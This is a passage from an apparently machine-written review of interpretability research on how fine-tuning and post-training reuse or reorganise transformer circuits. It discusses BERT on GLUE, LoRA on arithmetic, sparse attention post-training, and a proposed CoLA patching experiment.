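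The location of the changes seems to matter. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA more trainable weights in the five layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2 percent, compared with 81.7 percent when they chose five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the difference was only half a point. They also used different learning rates in the selected layers, which might account for part of the gain if they didn't do the same for the random layers.

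One of their results is more consistent with reuse. The pretrained model scored only 0.9 percent on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The circuit for these problems shared 470 of its 1,000 highest-scoring edges with the combined circuits for the separate operations, while the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 357. The model may have learned to solve the new problems partly by combining computations it also uses for simpler ones.

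### When new wiring counts as a new mechanism

Each head in a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, and later heads read from that vector through their query, key and value matrices, so an edge between two heads has no weight of its own. An edge gets stronger when one component's output lines up better with what another component reads. Fine-tuning can therefore connect two existing heads in a new way by making small changes to either of them.

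Suppose pretrained BERT has one head that detects words shared by two sentences and another that detects negation, and uses each separately to predict missing words. Suppose fine-tuning on MNLI then connects both heads to a neuron that activates when the sentences share words and only one is negated. The heads already extracted this information before fine-tuning, but the test for contradiction is new if no part of the pretrained model combined their outputs.

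Fine-tuning has reused two components that each have a function and built a computation from input to answer that combines them. Whether this counts as reuse or construction depends on whether "mechanism" means a component or the whole computation. It is more useful to test whether the combined signal already existed in the pretrained model and affected its predictions, which can't be determined by counting shared heads or edges.

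A large change in a model's connections can also leave its function almost unchanged. Yao and colleagues found an example in pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, when they traced subject–verb agreement in Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 99.0 percent after 2,000 steps and 94.8 percent after 143,000. Two heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early on, but a different head did so later. Many of the neurons that detected the number stayed the same, although the head they acted through changed.

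### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies of next-token models again find that much of a circuit survives fine-tuning, though the amount depends on the training method. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt biases the model's answer. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared many of their top 5 percent of edges, only slightly fewer than the circuits for low and high anchors shared within one model. The comparison between low and high anchors gives a sense of how much two circuits for nearly the same task differ without fine-tuning.

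*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. At their best scores on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than supervised models did. Supervised fine-tuning reorganised heads more broadly and made a new set of them important. BERT's fine-tuning is supervised, so results from models trained by reinforcement learning may overstate how much of its circuits would survive.

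Other kinds of post-training also tend to leave old abilities in place. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews studies in which models got better at using information in the prompt largely through mechanisms they already had. In another study it cites, training on preferred answers led a model to bypass a pretrained ability without removing it.

Continued training can make a model much less dependent on a circuit it used before, so finding the same circuit before and after training doesn't show that the model still needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining, including a final stage on curated text. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing a small circuit after that stage did no more damage than removing an equally large random set of components. Removing a larger circuit reduced accuracy to 28–30 percent, compared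 with 38–63 percent for the random set. On a task that requires choosing the right name, the circuit's necessity fell from 50–70 percent before the final stage to 9–13 percent after it.

### Reorganisation under sparse post-training

Retraining can also change how a model works without much effect on what it predicts. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few attention links between tokens as possible. Each link has a gate that is either open or closed, with a probability that depends on the two tokens. Training solves

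$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\left[\lvert A_l \rvert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau$$

where $\lvert A_l \rvert$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the highest error allowed. The penalty on open gates automatically gets stronger while the error is below this limit and weaker when it is above.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 percent of its attention links and OLMo 0.44 percent. Their target losses were slightly higher than their original losses: 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo.

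Draye and colleagues then used activation patching to find how many heads account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task where GPT-2 repeats a sequence of letters, the number fell from 61 to 9. The remaining heads had cleaner attention patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across the tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

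Some of the reduction from 61 heads to 9 could be simple pruning, if those 9 already did the essential work. But training also changed the attention patterns, and work that had been spread over many heads became concentrated in a few, so a model can reorganise substantially while its loss barely changes.

The same could have happened when Prasanna and colleagues retrained parts of BERT. Their small subnetworks scored about 0.76 on MNLI after fine-tuning, but the score doesn't show that any of them recovered the full model's mechanism. If anything, reorganisation was more likely in BERT, because the subnetworks had lost most of their heads and MLP blocks and were trained only to fit the labels, while Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model to imitate the original one.

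### How much carries over to BERT on GLUE

Published comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning seem to cover only models that predict the next token, not BERT or similar encoders. The finding that fine-tuning can preserve and redirect old computations probably applies to BERT, since the components work in the same way and Merchant and colleagues showed that its lower ten layers can stay frozen during fine-tuning on MNLI. The proportions found in these studies probably don't apply to BERT.

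One obstacle is that pretrained BERT cannot yet classify GLUE examples. Llama can name the object in a box before fine-tuning, so researchers can trace how it does so. BERT's classifier starts from random values, so there is no behaviour on MNLI to trace until training begins. GLUE is closer in this respect to Wang and colleagues' mathematics tasks than to entity tracking. It also resembles the mathematics tasks in that the model trains directly on the task.

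Circuit studies use short prompts that researchers can change one word at a time, and each prompt has a single correct word as its answer. MNLI's sentence pairs are varied and may require many different mechanisms, so a circuit averaged over all the pairs might not describe any of those mechanisms well.

CoLA would be a better place to start, because some of its grammatical distinctions also affect word prediction. Researchers could mask the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and trace which heads lead pretrained BERT to give "are" a higher probability than "is". They could then give the complete sentences to a copy fine-tuned on CoLA and patch the same heads between the correct and incorrect versions. If this reversed the classifier's judgement, and patching an equal number of other heads did not, the classifier would be relying on the agreement circuit from pretraining.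 If the old circuit still predicted verbs but patching it had no effect on the judgement, the classifier would be using a different mechanism.
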